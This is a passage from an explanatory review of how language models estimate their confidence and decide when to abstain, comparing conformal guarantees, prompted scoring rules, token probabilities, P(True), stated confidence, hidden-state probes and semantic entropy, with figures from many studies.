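Newer models have the same difficulty. *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?* used TriviaQA, a set of trivia questions, to train and calibrate a selector, a component that decides whether to release an answer, for Qwen3-14B, an open model with 14 billion parameters. On new TriviaQA questions, across thresholds of 65% and 85%, the selector raised coverage (the share of questions answered) from 20% to 31% and cut the share of wrong answers from 23% to 14.5%, compared with applying thresholds to the original model's calibrated confidence. On NQ-Open, another question set, the selector still did better than the original confidence, but its average score was lower than that of declining every question.

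### What a conformal guarantee covers

Conformal abstention methods decide when a system should decline to answer, and they come with a statistical guarantee. As *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?* explains, the guarantee limits the chance that the system gives a wrong answer to a question, counting declined questions as well as answered ones. A system that never answers therefore meets any limit. The error rate among the answers given can exceed the limit. With a limit of 5%, a system that answers half of all questions could be wrong on 10% of its answers, and one that answers a tenth of them could be wrong on half.

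The guarantee also assumes exchangeability, which roughly means that the new questions and those used to set the rule behave as if they came from one shuffled pool. This assumption can fail when users start asking a different kind of question, which is also when a system is most likely to be overconfident.

Users who see only the answers would care more about the error rate among those answers. *I-CALM* (Zong, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes a rule that uses a model's stated confidence to guarantee a limit on that rate.

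### Does a language model's confidence affect whether it answers?

All these methods apply an external threshold to a model's output. A chatbot usually decides for itself whether to answer, and that decision may not depend on its confidence. Kumaran, Daw and colleagues (2026) tested the connection in *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior*, using 1,000 factual questions, each with four possible answers.

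First, each model had to choose one of the four options, and the researchers took its confidence from the probability it gave to its choice. They then asked the same questions with a fifth option, to abstain. They told the models to be cautious and warned that some questions might have no correct answer, although all of them did. GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, declined 57% of the questions. Its confidence in the first round predicted which questions it declined far better than their difficulty, their wording or how easily relevant text could be found in Wikipedia. The model was equally likely to answer or abstain when its confidence was about 77%.

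To test whether confidence causally affects abstention, Kumaran and colleagues altered the internal activity of Gemma 3 27B, an open model from Google. They averaged its activity over 25 questions where it was confident and over 25 where it was not, then subtracted the second average from the first. Adding this difference while the model processed new questions cut abstention from about 28% to 7%, and subtracting it raised abstention to 66.5%. They estimated that about two-thirds of the effect came from shifts in confidence and a quarter from a change in how the model turned confidence into a decision.

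This is good evidence that confidence influences abstention, though the design favours that result. The researchers counted a case as confident when the model strongly preferred its best answer to abstaining. The added signal may therefore have pushed the model directly towards or away from abstaining, as well as changing its confidence in the answers.

GPT-4o was also not very reliable at choosing which questions to decline. It got 64% right when it had to answer everything and 69% of the questions it answered right when it could abstain. If its answers had otherwise stayed the same, it would have got about 60% of the declined questions right. Its confidence was a much better guide to whether it was right than its decisions to abstain were, with an area under the ROC curve of 0.90 on a separate set of questions. Applying an external threshold to that confidence should have worked better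 than letting the model decide.

### Stating the stakes in the prompt

Kalai and colleagues propose that tests state the scoring rule in the question, so that a model can take more or fewer risks as the stakes change. They mostly reward abstaining instead of penalising mistakes. A right answer scores 1, a wrong one scores 0 and abstaining scores *t*, so a model scores higher on average by answering when its chance of being right is above *t*. A reward of 0.75 for abstaining gives the same threshold as a penalty of 3 for a wrong answer.

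Kumaran and colleagues told models to abstain if they were less than a given percentage confident, and varied the percentage from 0 to 100. Abstention rose with the stated threshold, but the models followed the instruction only loosely. When GPT-4o's measured confidence was 80%, it was as likely to abstain as to answer at a stated threshold of only 46%. GPT-4o's decisions depended nearly twice as much on its confidence as on the stated threshold, while those of DeepSeek's 671-billion-parameter model depended on the two almost equally.

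Gemma abstained on fewer than 5% of questions with the first prompt wording until the threshold reached 80%. The researchers then tried 20 paraphrases and used the one that made it abstain most often at a threshold of 100%. They left a fifth model, Llama 3.1 70B, out of the analysis because it had abstained on only 4% of questions in the earlier test. The results therefore describe models and prompts that had already been shown to produce abstention.

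Zong and colleagues told GPT-5 mini how many points it would get for a right answer, a wrong answer and "I don't know". They tested it on PopQA, a set of about 14,000 factual questions, many on obscure subjects. If a right answer earns 1 point, a wrong answer loses *L* and abstaining earns *g*, then answering and abstaining have the same expected score when the chance of being right is (*L* + *g*)/(1 + *L*). The table compares this break-even chance with the share of questions the model answered.

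| Points for "I don't know" | Break-even chance, no penalty | Questions answered | Break-even chance, penalty of 1 | Questions answered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| not mentioned | 0% | 88% | 50% | 85% |
| 0.2 | 20% | 77% | 60% | 69% |
| 0.4 | 40% | 76% | 70% | 69% |
| 0.6 | 60% | 74% | 80% | 68% |
| 0.8 | 80% | 74% | 90% | 65% |

Mentioning a reward for abstaining reduced the share of questions answered by 11 to 16 percentage points. Raising the reward from 0.2 to 0.8 reduced it by only another 3 or 4 points. Yet the break-even chance, above which answering scores better on average than abstaining, rose by 60 points without a penalty for wrong answers and by 30 with one. With a reward of 0.4, raising the penalty from 1 to 100 made almost no difference. When abstaining earned 40 points and a right answer earned 1, the model should never have answered, but it still answered 68% of the questions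 that it could get right.

The prompts used for the table already asked the model for a confidence figure. I-CALM, the full method, adds five general principles, such as telling the truth and not assuming things without evidence. After each "I don't know", the model had to give its best guess, which let the researchers check whether it had declined the right questions. With a penalty of 1 and a reward of 0.4, GPT-5 mini declined 64% of the questions it would have got wrong and 19% of those it would have got right. It answered 56% of all questions, and 36% of those answers were wrong, compared with about half when it simply answered every question it was willing to.

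This is an improvement, but not enough for the announced stakes. Answering broke even at 70% accuracy, and the model's answers were right only 64% of the time. It earned about 0.34 points per question, while declining every question would have earned 0.4.

Zong and colleagues also compared I-CALM with a threshold on the model's stated confidence, set so that both methods answered the same number of questions. The threshold gave fewer wrong answers for GPT-5 mini (32%, against 36% with I-CALM). I-CALM did slightly better for Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite and clearly better for the small model Llama 3 8B (52%, against 57% with the threshold).

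### Willing to abstain, but not at the stated threshold

A model that abstains more after reading a scoring rule may be reacting to the mention of abstaining rather than to the rule's threshold. Moon (2026), in *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance*, separated these effects. Moon tested 12 checkpoints (saved versions) of four open models with 3 to 8 billion parameters, taken from three stages of post-training. The main test had 1,000 short factual questions, half from TriviaQA and half from PopQA. Moon used 500 of them to compare ways of offering the option to abstain.

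The basic prompt used Kalai and colleagues' wording to state the threshold and the reward for abstaining. A second version added the line "Reply with only your answer, or with 'I abstain'." At a threshold of 75%, this line raised the average abstention rate from 20% to 91%. With no scoring rule in the prompt, it raised the rate from 4% to 54%.

Raising the threshold from 50% to 90% should have increased abstention, but it did not. With the extra line in place, abstention fell by 0.8 percentage points, though it had little room to rise because the checkpoints were already declining 93% of questions at the lower threshold. Without the line, it had plenty of room to rise but fell by 5.5 points. Other changes of wording had larger effects. At 75%, two paraphrases of the rule produced abstention rates of 35% and 10%. Allowing the model to say "I don't know", with no threshold, produced a rate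 of 55%.

Moon also looked for decisions that no consistent policy could produce. If a system declines a question when it needs to be 50% sure, it should not answer the same question when it needs to be 90% sure. Without the extra line, the checkpoints made such reversals on 13.5% of questions on average, and one did so on 40%. Some reversals may be noise. Others would be less irrational if the stated threshold changed the model's estimate of its chance of being correct, which it might have done.

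The problem could be that the models estimate their own chances of being correct poorly, so Moon supplied the probabilities. For each of 50 questions, the prompt gave a model its own earlier answer, the probability that the answer was correct and the scoring rule, then asked whether to answer or abstain. On a scale where 0 means ignoring the threshold and 1 means following it exactly, the average was 0.04. Two of the four models relied partly on their own assessment of the answer instead of the stated probability, so the test did not isolate how they used the threshold. When the prompt included only the numbers, the average rose to 0.18, which is still low.

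Larger models did better on this test, but their decisions about their own answers hardly changed:

| Model | Response to the threshold when told the probability (0 to 1) | Change in abstention as the threshold rises from 50% to 90% |
|---|---|---|
| OLMo 2 7B | 0.01 | −0.4 points |
| OLMo 2 32B | 0.25 | +0.6 points |
| OLMo 3 7B | 0.09 | +0.2 points |
| OLMo 3.1 32B | 0.13 | +0.8 points |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.15 | −0.6 points |
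| Qwen3-14B | 0.46 | +3.4 points |

The figures in the middle column for the larger models and Qwen3-8B come from only 20 questions each. Still, Qwen3-14B could make some use of a threshold when the prompt gave the probability, but mostly failed to when it had to judge its own answer.

The much larger models that Kumaran and colleagues tested responded more clearly, as did four leading 2025 models in Kalai and colleagues' experiment. The studies used different questions and prompts, so they cannot show that size is the reason. None of them included the strongest models of late 2026.

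### Applying the threshold outside the model

The alternative is to let the model answer everything and have a separate program decide which answers to release. Moon tried this with P(True), a confidence score based on asking the model whether its answer is correct. Moon used questions with known answers to convert the scores into estimated chances of being right, and released only answers whose estimate was above a threshold. Raising the threshold could therefore never increase the number of answers released.

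With the extra line in the prompt, the 12 checkpoints answered between 7% and 9% of questions at every threshold. With the external rule, they answered 46% at a threshold of 50%, 17% at 75% and 4% at 90%. Moon scored both methods by giving 1 for a right answer, 0 for a wrong one and the threshold value for abstaining. At 50%, the external rule scored 0.067 higher per question, and it scored higher for all 12 checkpoints. At 75% the difference was too small to be sure of, and at 90% it was 0.006. The gain at 50% probably came from answering more questions, because when both methods answered the same number, neither was clearly better at choosing which ones to answer.

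Without the conversion step, the raw scores led to so many wrong answers at 75% that declining every question would have scored higher. The conversion also needed enough labelled questions. For OLMo 3 7B, again at 75%, a conversion based on 100 did worse than declining everything, while one based on 200 did better.

Those labelled questions also have to resemble the ones that users ask. When Moon set the conversion on TriviaQA and applied it to the more obscure PopQA questions, the external rule answered 29% of them at a threshold of 75% and scored lower than it would have by declining them all. When the conversion was set on PopQA and applied to TriviaQA, the rule was too cautious, which did less harm. It still beat the prompt at a threshold of 50%, and the two did not clearly differ at 75%.

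## Where does a language model's confidence come from?

An external threshold can only work as well as the confidence figure it uses. Watson computed its figure with a formula fitted to old clues. A language model has no such stage, so developers take the figure from the probabilities the model assigns to the words in its answer, its own evaluation of the answer, a confidence number it generates, a classifier trained on its internal activity, or the agreement among repeated answers.

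### The probability of the words

Language models write in tokens, which are words or pieces of words, often three or four characters long. At each step the model gives every token in its vocabulary a probability and picks one. The probability of a whole answer *s* to a question *x* is the product of the probabilities of its *N* tokens, each calculated from the question and the tokens already written:

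$$P(s \mid x) = \prod_{i=1}^{N} P(s_i \mid s_{<i}, x)$$

Multiplying the probabilities of three tokens, 0.9, 0.8 and 0.95, gives an answer probability of 0.68. The model computes the token probabilities anyway, so using them takes no extra computation, but a developer needs access to them. Anyone who runs an open model has that access. *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy* (Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues, 2024) reports that GPT-4's token probabilities were unavailable at first but later became available. *Speaking in Self-Assessing Tongues* (2026), a study of machine translation, notes that closed models often return the probabilities of the chosen token and its most likely alternatives.

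Multiplying token probabilities penalizes longer answers. If every token has a probability of 95%, a two-token answer gets 90% and a 20-token answer gets 36%. The usual remedy is to average the logarithms of the token probabilities instead of adding them, which puts both answers at 95%. Farquhar and colleagues found that this helped, though they say it has little theoretical justification.

Averaging also gives weight to tokens that don't affect whether the answer is right. In "The capital of Connecticut is Hartford", only "Hartford" answers the question. Orgad, Toker and colleagues (2024), in *LLMs Know More Than They Show*, measured the effect on trivia questions with Mistral 7B Instruct, a small open model. Averaging the scores of all the tokens gave an area under the ROC curve of 0.60, where 0.5 is guessing, while taking the lowest score among the tokens of the exact answer gave 0.75.

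With reasoning models, which write out a long chain of working before they answer, researchers must also choose whether to include the reasoning tokens in the average. *Strong yet Controllable LLM Abstention without Learning to Abstain* (2026) leaves them out, although the probabilities of the answer still depend on them. A model that has already reached "Hartford" in its working will probably repeat it with near certainty, so the average may be a poor guide to whether the working was sound.

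Different wordings of one answer also compete for probability, as "computer" and "PC" do in an example from Holtzman, West and colleagues (2021), *Surface Form Competition*. Kuhn, Gal and Farquhar (2023), in *Semantic Uncertainty*, imagine a model that answers "What is the capital of France?" with "Paris" at a probability of 0.5, "It's Paris" at 0.4 and "London" at 0.1. The two correct wordings have a combined probability of 0.9, although the most likely one has only 0.5. *Increasing Probability Mass on Answer Choices Does Not Always Improve Accuracy* (2023) measures the loss by subtracting the probability of the one wording that counts from the total for all wordings of the answer, which gives 0.4 here.

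A false sentence can be made up of probable words. *Can LLMs Express Their Uncertainty?* (Xiong, Hu et al., 2023) gives the example "Chocolate milk comes from brown cows", in which every word follows naturally from the ones before it.

Lettered options keep a model from splitting its probability between different wordings of the same answer, because each answer is a single token such as "B". *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know* (Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues, 2022) tested Anthropic models with up to 52 billion parameters that had only been pre-trained. In this format, the largest models gave well-calibrated probabilities on a wide range of multiple-choice questions. Replacing the last option with "none of the above" made both accuracy and calibration much worse, and even the largest model chose that option too rarely. Comparing options is evidently easier for the models than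 judging whether any of them is right.

### Temperature scaling

Post-training can upset this calibration by pushing the model towards whatever earned the most reward. Temperature scaling is the standard repair. It raises each probability to the power 1/*T*, where *T* is a constant called the temperature, and rescales the results so that they add up to 1:

$$\tilde{p}_i = \frac{p_i^{1/T}}{\sum_j p_j^{1/T}}$$

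A temperature above 1 pulls the probabilities closer together. With two options and a temperature of 2.5, a confidence of 99% becomes 86%, 90% becomes 71%, and 50% stays at 50%. Developers choose the temperature that best fits a set of questions with known answers. Guo and colleagues found that adjusting the temperature was the simplest and fastest correction they tried, and often the most effective. Kadavath and colleagues used a temperature of 2.5 on a model trained with human ratings. The model's calibration had looked very poor, and this adjustment largely fixed it on three tests.

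When each question has two answer options, temperature scaling keeps the answers in the same order of confidence, so it cannot improve discrimination. A single temperature also cannot fix a model that is overconfident on one subject and well calibrated on another.

### Asking the model to judge its own answer

Kadavath and colleagues also introduced two measures that turn an open question into one with fixed options. For P(True), the model first answers in the ordinary way. A second prompt then shows it the question and the proposed answer, and asks whether the answer is (A) true or (B) false. The confidence is the probability of "true" as a share of the two:

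$$P(\text{True}) = \frac{p(\text{true})}{p(\text{true}) + p(\text{false})}$$

This requires one short extra request and access to the probabilities of the two labels. A developer without that access can ask repeatedly and count how often the model replies "True". *Evaluating and Calibrating LLM Confidence on Questions with Multiple Correct Answers* (2026) tests this variant. Moon asked with the options in both orders and averaged the results to cancel out any preference for one letter.

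P(True) was poorly calibrated in Kadavath and colleagues' tests when the prompt had no worked examples, and it usually stayed near 50%. Adding 20 examples helped, mostly by improving calibration rather than discrimination. Showing the model five of its own sampled answers before asking about one of them also helped, clearly on questions with short answers and less on programming and mathematical word problems. For "Who was the third president of the United States?", the prompt listed James Monroe, John Adams, George Washington and Thomas Jefferson (twice), and then asked whether James Monroe was right.

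P(True) has an obvious weakness, since the same model produces the answer and judges it. Kadavath and colleagues found that models of every size judged answers from smaller models more easily than answers from larger ones, and suggested that a model's own answers may be near the limit of what it can judge. In Orgad and colleagues' tests with Mistral 7B Instruct, P(True) scored 0.66 on trivia. It scored 0.45, slightly worse than guessing, on Winobias, which tests whether a model can identify whom a pronoun refers to.

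P(IK), the probability that "I know", is a forecast of whether a model will answer a question correctly, made before the model answers. Kadavath and colleagues sampled 30 answers to each training question and counted how many were right. They then added an extra output to the model and trained the whole network to predict that share from the question alone. If 20 of the answers were right, the target was two-thirds. Once trained, P(IK) takes very little compute to use, because the system can decline a question before writing anything.

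It is weaker on unfamiliar material. The table gives the area under the ROC curve for the 52-billion-parameter model after two kinds of training, neither of which included the mathematical word problems.

| Test | Trained on trivia only | Trained on trivia, arithmetic, story completion and programming |
|---|---|---|
| Trivia | 0.86 | 0.87 |
| Arithmetic | 0.93 | 0.99 |
| Story completion | 0.61 | 0.85 |
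| Programming | 0.69 | 0.88 |
| Mathematical word problems | 0.62 | 0.75 |

Discrimination can carry over to a new task when calibration does not, as the arithmetic results show. The trivia-trained version ranked arithmetic questions well, but its Brier score was 0.194, compared with 0.042 after training on arithmetic. That trivia-trained version was mostly underconfident on new tasks.

P(IK), a model's estimate of the probability that it knows the answer, could reflect how hard a question is for anyone rather than what that model knows. To test this, Kadavath and colleagues trained two models of about equal ability on different text. Each was somewhat better at predicting its own results than the other's. The effect was small, so general difficulty probably accounts for much of what P(IK) measures.

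### Asking for a number

Measuring stated confidence requires only the ability to prompt the model. *When Calibration Rankings Reverse* (2026) gives the model a question and its own response, then asks for a confidence score from 0 ("completely unsure") to 100 ("absolutely certain").

Tian, Mitchell and colleagues (2023), in *Just Ask for Calibration*, found that such numbers could be surprisingly good. They tested GPT-3.5, GPT-4, two versions of Claude and Llama 2 70B on 1,000 trivia questions, 1,000 science questions and the 817 questions of TruthfulQA, which invite common misconceptions. Most of the companies did not reveal token probabilities at the time, so Tian and colleagues asked each question ten times and used the share of the most common answer as an estimate of the model's underlying probability. These are the calibration errors for two of the models, where lower is better:

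| Source of confidence | GPT-3.5, trivia | GPT-3.5, TruthfulQA | GPT-4, trivia | GPT-4, TruthfulQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Share of ten sampled answers | 0.140 | 0.451 | 0.078 | 0.445 |
| Stated number, one guess | 0.068 | 0.389 | 0.024 | 0.350 |
| Stated numbers, four guesses | 0.054 | 0.203 | 0.041 | 0.198 |

In the last row, the model listed four possible answers with a probability for each, and Tian and colleagues kept the most likely one. Considering alternatives reduced overconfidence most on TruthfulQA. Asking the model to reason step by step first did not improve calibration. Converting phrases such as "highly likely" to percentages did no better overall than having the model give numbers directly.

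The gains were mainly in calibration. GPT-3.5's ability to choose which trivia questions to answer barely changed. The area under its accuracy-coverage curve was 0.869 with sampling and 0.879 with a stated number. For Claude 1, the area fell from 0.915 to 0.839.

Xiong and colleagues reported less encouraging results the same year. They tested GPT-3, GPT-3.5, GPT-4, Vicuna and LLaMA 2 on harder material, including arithmetic, professional law and business ethics. Most of the confidence levels the models stated were between 80% and 100%, usually in multiples of five, but accuracy was much lower. The researchers suggest that the models may be imitating how people talk about confidence. The area under the ROC curve was 0.522 for methods that used only the model's text and 0.605 for methods that used its internal probabilities, so neither detected mistakes well.

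Overconfidence persists in later models. *On the Effectiveness of Reward Functions in Reinforcement Learning for Confidence Calibration* (Tan, Lin and colleagues, 2026) cites recent evidence of it both in models that were only pre-trained and in models that were then trained with reinforcement learning.

Bunching is a separate problem. If a model attaches 95% to most of its answers, no threshold can sort them. *Evaluation Pitfalls and Sparsity Limitations in LLM-based Confidence Estimates for Classification* (2026) spreads the figures out by looking at the digits the model could have written instead. *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models* (2026) uses a simple version of this idea. The model begins its confidence with "0.", and *P*(*d*) is the probability that the next digit is *d*:

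$$c = \sum_{d=0}^{9} P(d)\left(\frac{d}{10} + 0.05\right)$$

If the model gives a 60% chance to the digit 9, 30% to 8 and 10% to 5, the confidence is 0.6 × 0.95 + 0.3 × 0.85 + 0.1 × 0.55 = 0.88. Another answer with 9 as its most likely digit might get a different confidence. The drawback is that the developer again needs token probabilities.

### Training a classifier on hidden states

Each layer of a language model produces a long list of numbers, called a hidden state, for every token. A probe is a small classifier trained to predict from these numbers whether an answer is right. The usual method resembles Watson's last step. A developer runs the model on questions with known answers, records the hidden state at a chosen layer and token, and fits a weight to each number in it. Using the probe afterwards adds almost no computation. The method requires labelled answers and access to the model's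 hidden states, so outsiders can use it only on open models.

Orgad and colleagues showed that the strength of the signal depends heavily on the choice of token. They tested four models with 7 or 8 billion parameters on ten datasets. The signal was strong just after the question, weakened as the model wrote, and peaked at the tokens of the exact answer. The table gives the area under the ROC curve for two of the models on three datasets.

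| Method | Mistral: trivia | Mistral: pronouns | Mistral: maths | Llama 3: trivia | Llama 3: pronouns | Llama 3: maths |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lowest token score in the exact answer | 0.75 | 0.53 | 0.71 | 0.79 | 0.61 | 0.89 |
| P(True) | 0.66 | 0.45 | 0.48 | 0.73 | 0.59 | 0.62 |
| Probe on the last token written | 0.71 | 0.82 | 0.74 | 0.81 | 0.86 | 0.82 |
| Probe on the exact answer | 0.85 | 0.92 | 0.92 | 0.83 | 0.93 | 0.95 |

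Orgad and colleagues also used the probe to choose among 30 sampled answers to each question. Accuracy rose on all three datasets, and by 30 to 40 percentage points for some kinds of question where the model showed no preference for the right answer. They conclude that a model can encode the right answer internally and still write a wrong one.

A probe's success may come partly from the labels used to train it. *The Confidence Manifold* (2026) compared probes trained on answers labelled right or wrong with label-free features of the hidden states, such as their overall size. The probes scored between 0.757 and 0.890 on three small models, and the best label-free feature reached 0.621. A probe can also succeed by detecting something simpler than an internal signal of correctness. In one task in *Detecting Errors in Large Language Model Responses* (2026), the correct label depended on whether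 an identifier existed in a fixed knowledge base. Knowing which identifier appeared was enough to predict a Qwen model's errors with a score of 0.983.

Probes also generalize poorly to new tasks. When Orgad and colleagues trained a probe on one dataset and tested it on another, it usually scored above 0.5. Token scores did about as well in most cases without any training, so this result is weak evidence for a general signal of truth. The probe improved on token scores only between similar tasks, such as two sets of factual questions.

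### Asking more than once

A model is more likely to be right when it gives the same answer every time than when its answers differ. The simplest measure of agreement is the share of sampled answers that match the system's final answer. Xiong and colleagues also weighted each answer by the model's stated confidence, dividing the total confidence for the matching answers by the total for all answers. If a model answers "Canberra" at 90%, "Canberra" at 80% and "Sydney" at 60%, the unweighted share for Canberra is 67% and the weighted share is 170/230, or 74%.

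Counting matches is easy for a single word and hard for sentences. Semantic entropy, which Kuhn and colleagues introduced and Farquhar and colleagues developed further, compares meanings instead. It works as follows:

1. Sample several answers to the same question. Farquhar and colleagues used ten, plus one more with the randomness turned down, which they took as the model's actual answer.
2. Put the first answer in a cluster. Compare each later answer with one member of every existing cluster, and ask a language model whether each of the two implies the other, given the question. If both do, the new answer joins that cluster. If it matches none of them, it starts its own.
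3. Add up the probabilities of the answers in each cluster and rescale the totals so that they sum to 1. Where token probabilities are not available, use each cluster's share of the answers.
4. Compute the entropy of the clusters, where $p_c$ is the probability of cluster *c*:

$$\text{semantic entropy} = -\sum_{c} p_c \ln p_c$$

Suppose the question is "What is the capital of Australia?" and the ten answers fall into clusters of six for Canberra, three for Sydney and one for Melbourne. The entropy is −(0.6 ln 0.6 + 0.3 ln 0.3 + 0.1 ln 0.1), or about 0.90 nats (the unit when the logarithm is natural). If all ten answers mean Canberra, they form one cluster with a probability of 1, and the entropy is 0 even if each answer is worded differently. Counting ten different wordings as separate answers would instead give an entropy of 2.30 nats, the maximum for ten samples.

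Semantic entropy describes the question as a whole, so in the first case "Canberra" and "Sydney" get the same score of 0.90. Because entropy is not a percentage, *Evaluating and Calibrating LLM Confidence on Questions with Multiple Correct Answers* converts it into a figure that is 1 when the entropy is 0 and falls towards 0 as the entropy grows. The conversion keeps the questions in the same order of confidence, but only labelled data can show whether answers with a converted figure of 70% are correct 70% of the time.

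Farquhar and colleagues tested the method on 30 combinations of six models and five sets of questions, covering trivia, general knowledge, biology, real Google searches and simple mathematics. The models were versions of LLaMA 2, Falcon and Mistral from 2023. The method's average area under the ROC curve was 0.790, compared with 0.698 for P(True) with worked examples, 0.691 for ordinary entropy over wordings, and 0.687 for a classifier on hidden states. Using each cluster's share of the answers worked about as well as using token probabilities, so anyone who can send a prompt can use the method.

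Longer texts need extra steps because two biographies of the same person can mention different facts without contradicting each other. Farquhar and colleagues had a model split GPT-4's biographies into single claims and write questions that each claim would answer. They then sampled three new answers to each question and measured the entropy of those answers together with the original claim. This method identified false claims better than asking the model whether each claim was likely to be true.

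The main practical objection is that ten samples take roughly ten times as much computing as one answer, and comparing them can involve up to 45 pairs. Kuhn and colleagues point out that the model doing the comparisons can be much smaller than the one answering. Taking fewer samples is risky. *Soft-Community Kernel Rényi Spectrum for Semantic Uncertainty Estimation in Large Language Models* (Li and Du, 2026) reports that, with its own variant of the method, three samples were far too few and more than ten added little.

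Clustering introduces its own errors. Asked when the broadcaster BSkyB launched its digital service, LLaMA 2 answered "1998" in one sample and "1 October 1998" in others. The method put these in separate clusters and wrongly flagged the answer as unreliable. Li and Du add that the result can depend on the order of the answers. Their variant lets an answer belong partly to several clusters, which improved discrimination on all four of their question sets.

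A model's answers to a question can also differ even when most of them are correct. Kadavath and colleagues credit Owain Evans with the example "Name a composite integer in the range [1,100]". A model that picks numbers at random from that range will be right about three times in four, but two of its answers will almost never match.

### Errors that repeat

The most serious limitation of entropy is that it cannot reveal an error the model makes every time. If the model is asked for the capital of Australia and all ten sampled answers are Sydney, the entropy is 0, just as it is when all ten are Canberra. Farquhar and colleagues state that their method detects confabulations, which are answers that are both wrong and arbitrary, but cannot detect mistakes that a model has learned consistently from its training data. Drawing more samples would not help, since they would only repeat the mistake.

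A probe could do better, because it learns from labels and does not depend on disagreement between sampled answers. Orgad and colleagues sampled 30 answers to each trivia question, sorted the questions by the pattern of answers, and trained probes to recognise each pattern from the hidden states behind a single answer. The probes scored between 0.84 and 0.90 at recognising questions that drew more than ten different answers, but only 0.59 to 0.67 at recognising questions where the model gave the same wrong answer at least half the time. Consistent mistakes therefore seem harder to detect from the model's hidden states as well as from its answers.

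### Which source is best?

Published comparisons disagree about which confidence signal is best. Tian and colleagues found stated numbers better calibrated than sampled probabilities, Ni and colleagues found token probabilities better on less common questions, and Xiong and colleagues found agreement better than stated numbers. *Same Answer, Different Confidence* (2026), which lists these three comparisons, shows that which signal does best can change with how a study measures confidence, even when the answers are the same.

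Hidden-state classifiers came first in Orgad and colleagues' tests and last in Farquhar and colleagues'. Much of the difference probably comes from where each team read the hidden state. Farquhar and colleagues used the final one. In Orgad and colleagues' tests on trivia with Mistral, a probe scored 0.71 on the last token and 0.85 on the exact answer. Their main comparison left out semantic entropy, so it does not show whether hidden-state classifiers would beat semantic entropy if they read the better token.

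A fairer test of hidden states is how much they add to the signals already available. *Detecting Errors in Large Language Model Responses* combined the signals from a model's output into one predictor, then added the hidden states. The area under the ROC curve rose by 0.002 for Qwen and 0.004 for Llama on the identifier task, where the output signals were already close to the maximum. On multiple-choice questions, it rose by 0.029 and 0.060 respectively. These gains are real but much smaller than the gaps in Orgad and colleagues' table, which compares probes with one output signal at a time.

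Even the method of marking answers can change the result. Moon compared the questions each model declined under a stated scoring rule with an equal number of questions that had the lowest P(True). The models' own choices lost about 7 more right answers per 100 questions declined. Moon also compared the models' choices with P(IK), obtained by prompting without any training, and they looked no worse. The result of this second comparison changed when Moon marked the answers with a text-matching program instead of a language model.

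### New subjects and reasoning models

Methods that learn from labelled answers tend to lose accuracy on new subjects, as P(IK) and Orgad and colleagues' probes did. Farquhar and colleagues' classifier also got worse when they trained it on a different set of questions from the test. Moon's conversion of P(True) failed in a similar way when it moved from trivia to more obscure facts. Semantic entropy needs no labels, so it isn't tied to the subjects in a training set, and its average score stayed between 0.78 and 0.81 across the three families of models. This is a good reason to prefer it when the questions are unpredictable and the system only has to rank them.

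There is less evidence on reasoning models. Measuring agreement between sampled answers takes more compute with these models, because each sample needs its own chain of reasoning. A probe on the hidden states could save compute by stopping a failing attempt early. *Operational Proto-Introspection in Looped Language Models* (2026) tested this on models that pass text through the same layers repeatedly. Early in the reasoning, before an answer appeared, the hidden states added little to a forecast that already accounted for the question's difficulty. They could still help distinguish right from wrong attempts at the same question, so they may be more useful for choosing among attempts than for deciding whether to answer.

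*Effectiveness of Hidden-State Probes for Localizing Reasoning Failures* (2026) trained a probe on each step of a model's reasoning to predict whether the final answer would be right. The probe was counted as missing a failure if, at the last step, it still gave a wrong answer at least a 50% chance of being right. It missed failures labelled "capability gaps" more often than those labelled "near misses". If those labels are a fair guide, the probe was less reliable on problems beyond the model's ability, where a warning matters most.

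*On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models* compared familiar with unfamiliar questions, before and after extra training in calibration. One measure took several samples and averaged the model's stated confidence in the most common answer. Training cut this measure's calibration error from 0.18 to 0.10 on familiar questions and from 0.31 to 0.18 on unfamiliar ones, so the model ended up about as badly calibrated on unfamiliar questions as it had been on familiar ones before training. The digit-based measure initially had a Brier score of 0.312 on unfamiliar questions, worse than the 0.25 it would have scored by giving every answer 50% confidence. Training lowered the score to 0.228.

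## What kinds of wrong answers do these systems give?

A confidence signal can detect an error only if the error affects what the signal measures, so which signal helps depends on how the answer went wrong.

### Wrong answers to reasonable questions

Language models sometimes make up details about obscure topics. Tech Brew (2025) reports that the search assistant Perplexity claimed surrogacy was illegal in the Czech Republic, where it is unregulated. Semantic entropy would flag the claim if Perplexity answered "legal" or "unregulated" when asked again, but not if Perplexity had copied the claim from a mistaken web page and repeated it every time.

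Other wrong answers repeat falsehoods that are common in the text models learn from. Lin, Hilton and Evans published TruthfulQA in 2021 to test for these. When asked whether coughing can stop a heart attack, OpenAI's GPT-3 answered that it can help. The best model at the time was truthful on 58% of the questions, compared with 94% for people, and the largest models generally did worst. Tian and colleagues' results for GPT-4 showed that agreement among a model's sampled answers is a poor guide to such errors.

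Newer chatbots resist at least some widespread falsehoods. *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda* (Huo, 2026) describes a test by the American broadcaster NPR and NewsGuard that used false stories spread by China, Iran and Russia. Popular chatbots mostly debunked the stories, and they passed them on uncritically less often than search engines did. The AI summaries above search results did worse than the chatbots. TruthfulQA covers folk beliefs rather than propaganda, so this is only indirect evidence that models have stopped repeating folk beliefs.

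A system can also attach a fact to the wrong person or event. According to The Decoder, Microsoft's Bing chatbot accused a journalist of committing the crimes he had reported on. Full Fact, a British fact-checking charity, found that the chatbot Grok mistook a video of a fire in Glasgow for one of an incident in Tel Aviv.

Similar names can cause the same mistake. SQuAD 2.0, a set of questions about Wikipedia passages, includes a question about the Western Bloc paired with a passage about the Eastern Bloc that does not contain the answer. Zhang, Liu and colleagues trained probes to recognise when a passage does not answer the question (*Training Negatives Still Matter After Calibrating Answerability Readouts*, 2026). For the open model Qwen2.5 7B, the area under the ROC curve was 0.947 when the training examples kept such misleading passages, and 0.923 when the researchers deleted them, leaving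 only the questions. Probes therefore benefit from training on misleading passages, though these figures cover every kind of unanswerable question in the set.

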